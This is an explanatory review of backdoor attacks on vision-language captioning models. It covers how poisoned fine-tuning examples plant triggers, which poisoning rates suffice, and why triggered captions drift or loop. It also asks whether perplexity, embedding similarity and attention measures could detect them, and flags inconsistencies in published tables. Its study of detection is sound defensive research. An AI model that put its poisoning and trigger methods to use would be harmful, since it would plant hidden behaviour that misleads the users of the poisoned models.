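# Semantic drift and incoherence in backdoored text generation as a detection signal

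## Backdoored captioning models and how their captions go wrong

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a machine-learning model during training. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the attack. Early research on backdoors dealt mostly with classifiers, where the attack swaps one label for another. In a model that generates text, the attack can alter a whole sentence, and the result is often visibly wrong. A caption may describe something that is not in the picture, repeat itself, or contain a phrase that doesn't belong.

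Several research groups have tried to use faults in generated text to detect backdoors. Whether this can work depends on which faults, if any, an attack leaves and how often models without backdoors make the same mistakes. Most of the direct evidence comes from image captioning, where a model describes a picture in a sentence, and visual question answering, where it answers a question about a picture.

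### How a model produces a caption

A vision-language model generates text from an image and, usually, a text prompt. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design as a chain of three parts. An image encoder turns the image into numerical features, a small adapter converts those features into the form the language model uses to represent words, and the language model generates text from the converted features and the prompt. In many captioning experiments, the prompt is just "a photo of".

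Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the system picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text so far. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SRD*, a paper on defending captioning models, write the probability of a whole caption as a product over these steps. With $I$ for the image, $q$ for the prompt and $w_1, \dots, w_T$ for the tokens of the caption $C$:

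$$P(C \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, I, q)$$

The term $w_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$, so each token's probability depends on both the picture and the preceding words. Given a photo of a dog on a beach and the words "a brown", the token "dog" gets a high probability because it fits both. A caption can stop matching the picture while each word still follows naturally from the last, or it can stay roughly true to the picture while the words stop fitting together.

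### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

Developers adapt a general model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on images paired with correct captions. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to make the example caption more probable given its image. An attacker exploits this by adding poisoned examples, in which the image carries the trigger and the caption contains the target text (the word, phrase or sentence the attacker wants the model to produce). The model learns to associate the trigger with the target text, while still learning normal captions for normal images from the clean examples.

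The attacker does not need control over the training procedure. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, that when the attacker can only contribute data, the same training objective applies to clean and poisoned examples. Attackers have many opportunities to contribute data because, as Yang and colleagues note, companies often outsource fine-tuning or run it on data from untrusted sources. In many experiments, the attack changes only the adapter and leaves the image encoder and the language model frozen. Attackers have a practical reason to prefer this, since the original weights of the other two parts are public and anyone could compare them with the suspect copy.

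Triggers vary. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses a patch of 20 by 20 pixels that covers less than 0.8% of the image. Other attacks spread a faint pattern over the whole image, and some put the trigger in the prompt. A triggered input is an image containing the trigger that is given to the finished model, and a poisoned caption is the text the model returns. Both differ from a poisoned training example, which helps plant the backdoor during training and which the model's user may never see.

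The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has tampered with. Published experiments use rates from 30% down to well under 1%. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) needed 116 poisoned examples, 0.5% of one dataset, to make the attack work almost every time. The rate an attack needs depends heavily on the trigger. When Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, a small image patch never produced the intended refusal message at a rate of about 1%, but it did so on 99% of triggered inputs at 5%. Triggers in the prompt worked nearly perfectly at 1%.

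"Worked" here means a high attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs whose output meets the attacker's goal. Lyu and colleagues count outputs that contain the exact target text, while Liang and colleagues count outputs that mention the target object. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on text-only models, defines success for generated text in much the same way, as output that matches or contains the attacker's chosen answer.

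Under all of these definitions, the rest of the sentence has no effect on whether an attack counts as a success. If the target text is "banana", both "banana banana banana" and a careful description of the photo with one stray "banana" count. A success rate of 99% is therefore compatible with anything from gibberish to a decent caption, and it doesn't measure how easy the attack would be to spot.

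### Semantic drift and incoherence

Take a photo of a brown dog running on a beach, for which a healthy model returns "a brown dog runs along a sandy beach". Here are three invented captions that a backdoored model might return instead:

- "a bowl of soup sits on a wooden table"
- "a brown dog runs a brown dog runs a brown dog runs"
- "a brown dog runs along call this number now a sandy beach"

The soup caption shows semantic drift, which means that the meaning of the output departs from what the input calls for. The sentence itself is fine, so a reader who cannot see the photo has no reason to doubt it. The looping caption is incoherent, which means that the fault lies in the text and is visible without the photo. It still describes the right animal doing the right thing. The caption with the telephone pitch is also incoherent, because the inserted phrase breaks the sentence in two. It drifts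 a little too, since the photo contains no number to call, but deleting four words restores the original caption.

In principle, a detector can identify incoherence from the output alone, but detecting drift requires comparing the output with something else, such as the image or a caption from a model that the defender trusts.

Real captions are not always easy to classify. Lyu and colleagues trained a backdoored model without the extra safeguard they had designed to protect the meaning of its captions. Some outputs repeated the target text. One contained the phrase "eating a spoon", which is grammatical but makes no sense as a description, and it is hard to tell whether the caption first stopped matching the image or stopped being coherent.

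The kind of fault also depends on the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues give several examples for a photo of a train. In one, the caption describes a "blue and white banana" travelling down the tracks, so one concept has replaced another but the rest of the sentence is intact. In another, the caption identifies the photo as the Mona Lisa, which is pure semantic drift in fluent English. In a third, the caption describes the train correctly, then adds the attacker's message on a separate line. Each sentence is intact, but the last is unrelated to the others. Some attacks are designed to avoid both drift and incoherence.

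Semantic drift can be the attacker's goal, as in an early attack on captioning models. In *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, presented at a conference in 2022 and posted in January 2024, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe a backdoored model that generates "sentences irrelevant to the given image". They poisoned 30% of the training data, always with the well-formed but unrelated caption "you are under attack". The attack succeeded on about 95% of triggered images in one dataset and 98% in another.

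Later work treats the same property as a weakness. In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) complain that rival attacks produce sentences that are incoherent and irrelevant to the image, which defeats the purpose of a hidden attack. In *SRD*, which proposes a defence, Xu and colleagues say that backdoor attacks often cause drift and incoherence, and they base their defence partly on that. "Often" is roughly right, though how far it holds varies from attack to attack.

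### Six attacks and what their output looks like

Six attacks recur throughout the research on this question:

- **BadNet** uses a small patch as its trigger, and in most captioning experiments a fixed target text takes the place of the caption.
- **Blended** mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, with output much like BadNet's: the target text and little or nothing about the picture.
- **TrojVLM** produces a caption that is true to the image, with a word, a sentence or a web address inserted somewhere in it.
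- **VLOOD** does the same, typically with the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection", and does not require the model's original training data.
- **Shadowcast** yields fluent, coherent text about the wrong concept.
- **VL-Trojan** returns a fluent stock sentence such as "The image depicts a photo of a banana", whatever the image shows.

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is only loosely a backdoor, because the original version adds no trigger at the time of use. The poisoned model identifies Joe Biden in an ordinary photo of Donald Trump, and it responds to an ordinary photo of junk food by describing the food's nutritional value. Other researchers have since adapted the method to a fixed target text, which makes it closer to a standard backdoor.

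Because attacks are adapted in this way, an attack's name is not a reliable guide to the text it produces. BadNet and Blended come from image classification and, strictly, specify only the trigger, not the output. Yang and colleagues make both attacks replace the entire answer, and use insertion only for TrojVLM and VLOOD. In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, BadNet captions still match human captions well once the target text is removed, whereas Shadowcast captions have almost nothing in common with them. The *SRD* experiments found the reverse, with BadNet captions badly damaged and Shadowcast captions largely usable. The two groups used different victim models and training data setups. A claim that a test "detects BadNet" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the BadNet captions in that experiment looked like.

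### How researchers measure the faults

Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency. It expresses how improbable a text is, per token, under some language model. For a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

If a language model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens at each step. If an odd token with probability 1/1,000 replaces the last one, the product falls to 1/16,000 and the perplexity rises to about 11.2. Researchers usually treat high perplexity as a sign of poor fluency.

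Averaging can hide an odd token, though. In a twenty-token text that otherwise resembles the first one, the same odd token raises the perplexity only from 2.8 to about 3.7. A looping caption may even score low, because a language model tends to assign high probability to a phrase that has already appeared twice. The soup caption would get an ordinary score, since the formula doesn't include the image.

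A defender who wants to know whether a caption reads oddly also needs to score it with a different model from the one that wrote it. The training objective in Lyu and colleagues' attack is the same average of log probabilities as in the exponent above, computed by the captioning model given the image. Training on poisoned examples therefore makes the target text probable for the backdoored model whenever the trigger is present. Xu and colleagues accordingly use a separate pre-trained language model for scoring in *SRD*.

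For drift, the standard tool is the sentence embedding. A sentence encoder, itself a neural network, maps a sentence to a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such vectors $u$ and $v$ agree:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *SRD*, one vector comes from a clean model's caption and the other from the backdoored model's caption for the same image. The soup caption should score low. The looping caption may score quite high because it is still about a running dog.

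BLEU counts how many of a caption's short word sequences also occur in captions that people wrote for the same image, and BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words. CIDEr makes a similar comparison against the whole set of human captions but gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Both need human captions, so they suit laboratory measurement better than live screening. The TrojVLM and VLOOD papers also delete the target text before computing these scores, so their figures cover only the rest of the caption, not the full sentence a user would read.

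Evaluating a test that flags suspicious outputs also requires its detection rate, the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean inputs it flags. A test that flags 90 of 100 triggered inputs and 5 of 100 clean ones has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that flags every input detects every attack. Cheng and colleagues report error rates instead. Their false acceptance rate is the share of poisoned samples the test misses, or 100% minus the detection rate, and their false rejection rate is the same as the false-alarm rate.

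Li and colleagues report a false triggered rate of between 2% and 5% for their object-oriented attack. This is the share of clean images for which the model produces the target caption anyway, so it measures a failure of the backdoor, not of a detector.

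## Why training on a fixed target text damages captions

Fine-tuning works by lowering a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct caption a low probability. When the data contain poisoned examples, the loss has two parts. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, a paper on filtering poisoned training data, write it as a clean term plus a poisoned term, and Lyu and colleagues use the same form for captioning. Let $D_c$ be the clean examples and $D_p$ the poisoned ones, with $\tilde I$ for an image that carries the trigger and $\tilde C$ for the caption the attacker supplies. Then:

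$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{D_c} \log P(C \mid I, q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p} \log P(\tilde C \mid \tilde I, q)$$

The clean term falls as the model gets better at describing ordinary images, and the poisoned term falls as it gets better at returning the attacker's caption when the trigger is present.

Written this way, the two terms have equal weight. When an attacker can only contribute data, the poisoned term has less weight because ordinary training averages over the whole dataset. At a 10% poisoning rate, its weight is 0.1. The terms barely conflict, though, so the lower weight matters less than it otherwise would. Only poisoned examples contain the trigger, so a model that can recognise it can satisfy both terms at once.

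### The shortcut

Suppose the attacker's caption is always "you are under attack", as in the 2022 captioning attack. Call it $c^*$. The poisoned term becomes

$$-\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p} \log P(c^* \mid \tilde I, q)$$

and a model can bring it close to zero with one rule: if the trigger is there, output $c^*$. The dog, the beach and the prompt play no part in the rule. Using them could not lower the loss any further, because once the model has recognised the trigger there is nothing left to predict. The clean term does not help either, since it never covers an image with the trigger. So no part of the objective protects the description of a triggered image.

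The model should also learn this rule easily. The background changes from one poisoned example to the next, while the trigger and the target stay the same, so updates that link the trigger to the target add up, and updates that link a particular dog or beach to the target tend to cancel out.

Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes backdoor triggers in these terms, as features that an attacker adds to the input and artificially correlates with the target. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) reports a test on a text-only classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When the input contained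 a planted trigger, the classifier always answered yes with high confidence, whatever the correct answer was.

In a vision-language model the shortcut bypasses the prompt as well as the picture. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, express this as an approximate equality. If $f$ is the backdoored model, then for any two questions $q$ and $q'$:

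$$f(\tilde I, q) \approx f(\tilde I, q')$$

Their detection test, Trap on Text, is built on this insensitivity.

### How the type of target shapes the damage

When the target replaces the whole caption, the shortcut covers every token. The output should be as fluent as the sentence the attacker chose, unrelated to the picture, and the same for every triggered image. Comparing several outputs would expose the attack even without the photos, since a healthy captioning model should not give a beach and a railway station the same sentence. If the attacker chose a bare web address or a line of code, the output will also read badly, but because of that choice rather than the training.

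Insertion is different because most of the poisoned caption still describes the image. The model needs the image to predict those words, so the loss on poisoned examples still trains it to use the image, and it can ignore the image only when predicting the target tokens. The description should therefore survive, with a break at each end of the target. In "a brown dog runs along call this number now a sandy beach", the word "call" is unlikely after "runs along", and "a sandy beach" is unlikely after "now". These breaks are already in the training data, because Lyu and colleagues insert the target at a random position in a human-written caption. A model that learned its poisoned examples perfectly would reproduce them.

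Lyu and colleagues argue that training on such sentences also disrupts the associations between words that the language model learned earlier, and that a small fine-tuning dataset is not enough to rebuild them. This would explain a phrase like "eating a spoon", which contains no target text. But the explanation can't be taken entirely literally, because they train only the adapter and freeze the language model. The language model's parameters can't have changed, so any disruption has to come through the features that the adapter passes to it.

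An attack that changes the depicted concept should leave neither a stock sentence nor a join between inserted text and the rest of the caption. In Shadowcast, a poisoned training image looks like one concept, such as Joe Biden, and its text describes it correctly. But the attacker has altered the pixels slightly so that the model extracts features resembling those of another concept, such as Donald Trump. The model therefore learns to link Trump-like features to text about Biden. Because that text is well formed, the resulting captions should be fluent but false. The change in meaning may also be small. Li and colleagues note that Shadowcast's designers intended it for swaps between similar concepts, and that it transfers poorly to targets from a different category. Naming the wrong politician is a serious error, but the caption still has almost the same words and much the same meaning as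 the correct one.

### Repetition is harder to explain

The two-term objective does not directly train the model to repeat itself. Human-written captions rarely loop, and if the attacker inserts the target once per caption, the training data contains no examples of it appearing twice. A model that fitted this data perfectly would produce the target once and continue the description.

A plausible conjecture is that the model repeats the target because training and use differ. In training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding words. In use, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, while the trigger remains in the image throughout. If the model has learned to produce the target when it sees the trigger more firmly than it has learned to produce it only once, it could produce the target again. Lyu and colleagues blame the repetition on the ordinary training loss,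 which they think can lead the model to neglect the image's content, but they do not isolate a mechanism.

A result from text-only models is consistent with the conjecture. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) examines explanations that a backdoored language model generated for 100 clean and 100 poisoned inputs. Over the first ten tokens of the explanation, the model paid relatively less attention to the input and more to the words it had just generated when the trigger was present. Relying heavily on its own output could make a model more likely to loop, but the comparison did not measure repetition.

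Repeated target text is also poorly documented. Lyu and colleagues give examples of it but do not count how often it occurs. They report caption scores for a model trained without their added safeguard, and the losses are modest. On the Flickr8k dataset, CIDEr falls from 116.5 to 112.9 with a one-word target and from 114.3 to 108.4 with a sentence as the target. These scores are a poor guide to repetition because they exclude the target text and may exclude its repeats as well. Xu and colleagues list unnatural insertions and forced phrases among the typical flaws of attacked captions, but they do not count repetitions either. Redundancy does occur, but its frequency and cause have not been established.

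### How often training presents the target

The shortcut argument explains what a model learns from poisoned examples. How firmly it learns the target depends partly on repetition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, work out the imbalance for text-only language models. They take a dataset of 10,000 examples, of which 10% are poisoned with the same target, and three epochs, meaning three passes through the data. The target then appears

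$$10{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 3 = 3{,}000$$

times, and each clean example appears three times. For comparison, they cite earlier research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in which a language model was extremely likely to reproduce a text that had occurred 359 times in its training data.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model must heavily overfit the target text. They report that backdoored models generate its tokens with unusually high and steady probability, a pattern they call "sequence lock" and use as the basis of a detector. On one of their datasets, the pattern was weak at low poisoning rates, as the exposure argument would predict.

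The ratio of 1,000 to 1 compares complete texts. The imbalance for individual tokens is much smaller because clean captions share many words and phrases. For example, "a man in a" may occur hundreds of times in clean data. When the target is inserted into captions, it still appears 3,000 times, but each caption around it appears only three times. The extra certainty should therefore be concentrated in the target and fade once the description resumes.

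Captioning experiments can be at least as lopsided. Xu and colleagues fine-tune on 5,000 images for up to 20 epochs with a 10% poisoning rate, so the target appears up to 10,000 times during training, even counting only one caption per image.

Repetition on this scale can also affect captions for images without the trigger. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluProbe* that it raises the model's prior for the target, the probability the model gives a word before the picture has had much influence. The visual evidence in a normal image hides this effect, so they added heavy noise to clean images and changed token selection to favour words that became more probable as the picture degraded. A model with "dog" as its backdoor target then described a skier in mid-air as a skiing dog, and a tennis player as a dog holding a racket. Models without backdoors also described things that weren't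 in the picture, but these varied from image to image.

The effect appears early in training. With the BadNet attack, the share of backdoored models that the method identified rose quickly over the first two epochs and levelled off around the third. The attack success rate followed roughly the same pattern. The clean examples do not remove the bias, probably because they nearly always come with a readable picture. They teach the model to output "skier" when the skier is visible, which leaves its predictions for unreadable images largely uncorrected.

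### Two opposite traces of the same insertion

An outside language model should assign an inserted target a much lower probability than the model that generated it does. A small invented example shows how large the difference can be.

Take a clean caption of ten tokens, and suppose that both models give every token a probability of 0.2. Its perplexity is 5. The backdoored model now inserts a two-token target. If the outside model gives each of the new tokens a probability of 0.0005, the perplexity of the twelve-token caption is

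$$\exp\left(\frac{10 \ln 5 + 2 \ln 2000}{12}\right) \approx 13.6$$

If the backdoored model gives each of them a probability of 0.99, its own perplexity for the same caption is

$$\exp\left(\frac{10 \ln 5 + 2 \ln (1/0.99)}{12}\right) \approx 3.8$$

The attack made the text much stranger by the outside model's standard but more predictable by the backdoored model's. If the backdoored model were used to score the captions, the attacked caption would therefore look more normal than the clean one.

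For simplicity, the example assumes that the other ten tokens keep their probabilities. But the word after the target follows a broken sentence, so the outside model may give it a lower probability. If that probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the perplexity rises further, to about 16.4.

The figure of 0.99 can also be too high for the start of the target. When the attacker inserts the target at random, a ten-token caption has eleven possible positions, so before the first word a perfectly trained model should give the target's opening token a probability of only about 0.09. This probability rises as the remaining positions run out. If the opening token gets 0.1 and the next one 0.99, the backdoored model's own perplexity is about 4.6, barely below the original 5. The excess certainty therefore appears mainly with longer targets, where each word makes the next predictable, and a one-word target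 may show little of it.

Other attacks can leave only one of these traces, or neither. If a fluent stock sentence replaces the whole caption and the backdoored model assigns every token a probability of 0.99, the caption's perplexity is about 1.01 under that model, but typical of ordinary English under an outside model. The backdoored model's high certainty is then the only trace. If the attack swaps one concept for another, the wording can vary with the image as in any other caption, so neither high certainty nor unusual wording need appear.

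### Attention to the trigger

If the shortcut account is right, the inner workings of a backdoored model should depend unusually strongly on the trigger. To look for this, Xu and colleagues put a patch of random noise in the top-left corner of an image and applied Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced selected output words. The heatmap was strongest over the patch for the backdoored model but not for a clean one, even though the patch was unrelated to the subject of the photo.

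They drew these maps at the last layer of the image encoder, which their attacks leave frozen. The clean and backdoored models extract the same features from the same picture, so the difference between the maps must come from the retrained part of the model after the encoder. The maps are evidence that the selected words depend on the patch, but not that the encoder processes the image differently.

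More direct evidence comes from attention weights. When a model generates a token, each of its attention heads distributes weight over the earlier tokens, including those that represent the image, and this determines how much each one contributes to the head's output. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity*, Rong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on science questions with pictures, using a patch as the trigger and a fixed refusal as the target. For each layer $l$ they computed the share of the answer token's attention $\alpha$ that went to the image:

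$$A^{(l)}_{\text{img}} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{image}} \alpha^{(l)}_t}{\sum_{t \in \text{image}} \alpha^{(l)}_t + \sum_{t \in \text{text}} \alpha^{(l)}_t}$$

The image's share was consistently higher for triggered inputs than for clean ones, so the text's share was lower. This fits the claim that the question stops mattering.

In an earlier paper, *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, the same group (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mapped attention over the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5. Attention was spread over the relevant parts of the scene in clean images, but in triggered images it shifted towards the patch in certain layers, an effect they call attention collapse. They measure it with entropy, which falls as attention becomes more concentrated. Entropy is about 6.4 when attention is spread evenly over all 576 tokens and about 1.4 when it is spread evenly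 over four.

Not all backdoors cause attention to collapse. Liu and colleagues point out that a trigger blended into the whole image gives attention no single place to collapse onto, and they sometimes found unusually high entropy with such triggers. Even patch triggers did not always cause collapse in newer models. In their tests, the entropy method detected 96% of patch-poisoned examples in InternVL2.5 but only 7% in LLaVA-NeXT.

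The researchers propose that only a few attention heads in the deeper layers change their behaviour. Some shift attention towards the part of the input that holds the trigger and away from the system instructions, the fixed text that sets up the model's role. Others do the reverse, which the researchers guess may help keep the output well formed. Averaging over all heads could hide both changes.

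Heatmaps and attention weights cannot prove that the trigger causes the output. An attention head can weight a token heavily without much effect on the final words, and a few well-chosen maps do not show how common a pattern is. Intervening in the model is a stronger test. Lyu and colleagues zeroed the embeddings of all image tokens except the 1% that contained the trigger, and the attack still succeeded at a high rate. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one output from this kind of test, in which the model produced the full target sentence and then a basic description, "a man wearing a white shirt and black pants". So the trigger tokens are nearly enough on their own to produce the target. However, they may also contain information from elsewhere in the picture, because image encoders mix information between its parts.

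It is also hard to judge the quality of a caption from a heatmap. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a question about a photo of food, one of the 32 tokens that the adapter passes to the language model covered a broad area including the trigger, while three others each focused on a different plate. The model was therefore processing the rest of the picture as well as the trigger. A bright spot over the trigger can appear whether the caption is a stock sentence that ignores the photo or an accurate description with one phrase that doesn't belong.

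## Measurements of poisoned captions against clean ones

Xu and colleagues measured caption quality for all six of the attacks introduced earlier by scoring the text itself. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on captioned photos from the COCO dataset, with 10% of the examples poisoned. They then scored each backdoored model's captions for COCO photos and for 1,000 photos from Flickr30k, a dataset not used in the fine-tuning. They published the final version at AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026.

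### The semantic fidelity score

Xu and colleagues designed their semantic fidelity score to fall when a caption drifts or stops making sense, which attack success rate does not do. They wanted such a score partly so that they could train a defence on it. Both of its components compare the backdoored model's caption with a clean model's caption for the same image.

The component for drift is semantic consistency (SC), the cosine similarity between the sentence vectors of the two captions:

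$$\mathrm{SC}(I) = \cos(v_{\text{clean}}, v_{\text{bd}})$$

The component for incoherence is linguistic fluency (LF), a ratio of perplexities under a separate language model:

$$\mathrm{LF}(I) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{clean}}(I)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{bd}}(I)}$$

The clean caption's perplexity is on top, so a clumsy poisoned caption pushes the ratio below 1. The invented caption from the previous section, whose perplexity rose from 5 to 13.6 after an insertion, would get 5/13.6, or about 0.37. The final score is a weighted average of the two components over the test images, with equal weights:

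$$\mathrm{SFS} = \alpha \, \mathrm{SC} + (1 - \alpha) \, \mathrm{LF}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Because consistency and fluency are weighted equally, very different faults can produce the same fidelity score. Suppose the caption about a bowl of soup gets 0.2 for consistency and 1.0 for fluency, and the caption interrupted by a telephone pitch gets 0.8 and 0.4. Both have a fidelity of 0.6. The looping caption could score higher than either, because it still describes the right dog, and its fluency ratio is above 1 if the repetition makes it more predictable than the clean caption.

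### Two attacks that succeed equally and fail differently

The following results are for triggered COCO images with no defence in place. All figures are on a percentage scale, although CIDEr can exceed 100.

| Attack | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Consistency | Fluency | Fidelity | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | 1.7 | 1.3 | 19.9 | 40.0 | 29.9 | 99.9 |
| Blended | 1.5 | 1.4 | 23.9 | 21.1 | 30.6 (as printed) | 99.5 |
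| TrojVLM | 22.6 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 38.6 | 49.0 | 99.8 |
| VLOOD | 22.5 | 81.2 | 56.4 | 45.0 | 50.7 | 99.8 |
| Shadowcast | 18.3 | 75.4 | 57.6 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 96.4 |
| VL-Trojan | 1.7 | 1.6 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 23.0 | 99.3 |

BadNet and TrojVLM both succeed more than 99% of the time, but BadNet captions share almost no wording with human descriptions of the photo, while TrojVLM captions still share a good deal. Their fidelity scores are 29.9 and 49.0. Both attacks produce awkward text, with nearly identical fluency scores of 40.0 and 38.6, which correspond to a perplexity around two and a half times that of the clean caption. The whole difference in fidelity comes from consistency, where TrojVLM scores three times as high because BadNet captions lose the content of the photo.

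The same split runs through the whole table. BadNet, Blended and VL-Trojan have consistency scores of about 18 to 24, and the other three have scores of 56 to 59. Flickr30k gives the same division at a lower level, with BadNet at 16.6 and TrojVLM at 44.8. (The Flickr30k results omit Shadowcast.)

The fluency column is harder to interpret. VL-Trojan scores only 27.8, even though in its original form it replaces the caption with a well-formed stock sentence. An ordinary sentence should keep fluency close to 100, because its words should be easy for an outside language model to predict. The target text in these experiments may have been odd. Length could also matter, because the opening words of any text are hard to predict and a very short caption has few later words to bring the average difficulty down. A low fluency score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the grammar is broken.

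Some of the printed numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives Blended a mean of 30.6, but its two components average 22.5. Other tables in the paper repeat 30.6, so the mistake may be in one of the components (a fluency of 37.3 would fit). At 22.5, Blended would be the most damaging of the six attacks, but at 30.6 it is slightly milder than BadNet. For VL-Trojan on Flickr30k, the paper gives 23.1 where the components give 21.3, probably because two digits were swapped. Shadowcast's fidelity on COCO is 53.4 in the main results and 57.8 in a comparison with other defences. None of these discrepancies is large enough to obscure the gap in consistency between the two groups, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

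### What a clean caption scores

Clean captions score below 100, so a fidelity of 49 is a smaller drop than it seems. An earlier version of the paper gives scores on images without the trigger for a clean model and three of the backdoored ones. On COCO, the clean model gets 76.5. A caption compared with an exact copy of itself would get 100, so the reference captions must have come from a different model or a different run. Two clean captions of the same photo can easily differ in wording and emphasis, and this ordinary variation lowers the score by more than 20 points.

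Without the trigger, the backdoored models score close to the clean model. BadNet scores 74.7, TrojVLM 74.8 and VLOOD 72.1. Adding the trigger lowers these scores by 44.8, 25.8 and 21.4 points, respectively. Relative to the scores without the trigger, caption fidelity falls by about 60% for BadNet and about a third for TrojVLM.

Xu and colleagues use VLOOD to argue that the older measures are inadequate. When the trigger is present, the model's BLEU-4 score rises from 22.2 to 22.5 and its CIDEr score rises from 75.8 to 81.2, while fidelity drops by 21.4 points. A researcher who looked only at word overlap would conclude that the trigger did no harm. The argument is sound but limited, because this VLOOD model was already a poor captioner without the trigger. Its CIDEr score was 75.8, compared with 109.7 for the clean model on the same photos.

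The new score also misses some problems. On Flickr30k photos without a trigger, the VLOOD model has higher fidelity than the clean model, 73.3 against 70.7, although its CIDEr is 12 points lower. Human captions and clean-model captions are different standards of comparison, and a model can move towards one while moving away from the other.

### Why this is not yet a detector

The 25-point drop between clean and triggered images is a difference between averages over many captions, but a defender's detector would have to judge one caption at a time. How well it could do this depends on how widely individual scores vary, which the averages don't show.

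The published averages for TrojVLM, 74.8 and 49.0, are consistent with either an excellent detector or a nearly useless one, depending on how much individual scores vary. The following error rates assume a threshold halfway between the averages and scores that follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the test misses about 0.5% of attacks and wrongly flags about 0.5% of clean captions. Both error rates rise to about 10% at 10 points and about 26% at 20 points. A wide spread is quite plausible because captions are short and one unusual word can double a caption's perplexity. Xu and colleagues do not propose a threshold or report a false-alarm rate, which is reasonable because they designed the score for training and evaluation rather than for screening.

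Both components are also hard to use in practice because they require a clean model's caption for the same image. Researchers in a laboratory know which model is clean because they trained it. A defender who had a clean captioning model of equal quality could use it instead of the suspect model.

### The same attacks in another laboratory

Two 2024 papers, which introduced TrojVLM and VLOOD, contain the other large sets of caption scores. In both, Lyu and colleagues attacked BLIP-2, another open vision-language model, and removed the target text from each caption before scoring it.

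By this standard, TrojVLM does almost no damage. With a whole sentence as the target, CIDEr goes from 114.7 on clean images to 114.3 on triggered ones on Flickr8k, from 96.6 to 99.4 on Flickr30k, and from 135.8 to 136.8 on COCO. BLEU-4 rises slightly on all three datasets, while METEOR, which gives more weight to how much of the human caption the output covers, falls slightly on all three. The trigger may make captions a little less detailed, so that more of what remains is right, but the effect is tiny in any case. In the OpenFlamingo experiments, by contrast, TrojVLM lowered CIDEr on COCO from 105.7 to 82.9. Part of that loss may come from the inserted text itself, if Xu and colleagues included it when scoring the captions.

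Results for other attacks differ far more between the two laboratories. The following table compares the COCO results from the VLOOD paper, which used BLIP-2 as the victim model, with those for OpenFlamingo. All figures are CIDEr scores, and a dash marks a missing clean-image score.

| Attack | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, triggered | BLIP-2, clean | BLIP-2, triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
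| None | 109.7 | | 134.7 | |
| BadNet | 101.2 | 1.3 | 120.4 | 114.1 |
| Blended | – | 1.4 | 125.6 | 3.4 |
| Shadowcast | – | 75.4 | 125.3 | 4.8 |
| VLOOD | 75.8 | 81.2 | 135.1 | 122.1 |

For BadNet, the triggered scores are 1.3 and 114.1, a gap that no difference in model quality could explain. Lyu and colleagues build their poisoned examples by inserting the target into a correct caption, so the model still learns to describe the photo. The OpenFlamingo results are what we would expect if the target had replaced the caption.

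Insertion does not explain why Blended and Shadowcast captions collapse on BLIP-2, though. On triggered Flickr8k images, both attacks score 7.8 on BLEU-4, 9.8 on METEOR, 29.9 on ROUGE-L (another word-overlap measure) and 6.9 on CIDEr. Both also get these same four scores on MiniGPT-4, a different model. Captions that varied with the photo would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so both models, under both attacks, were most likely returning the same stock caption for every image.

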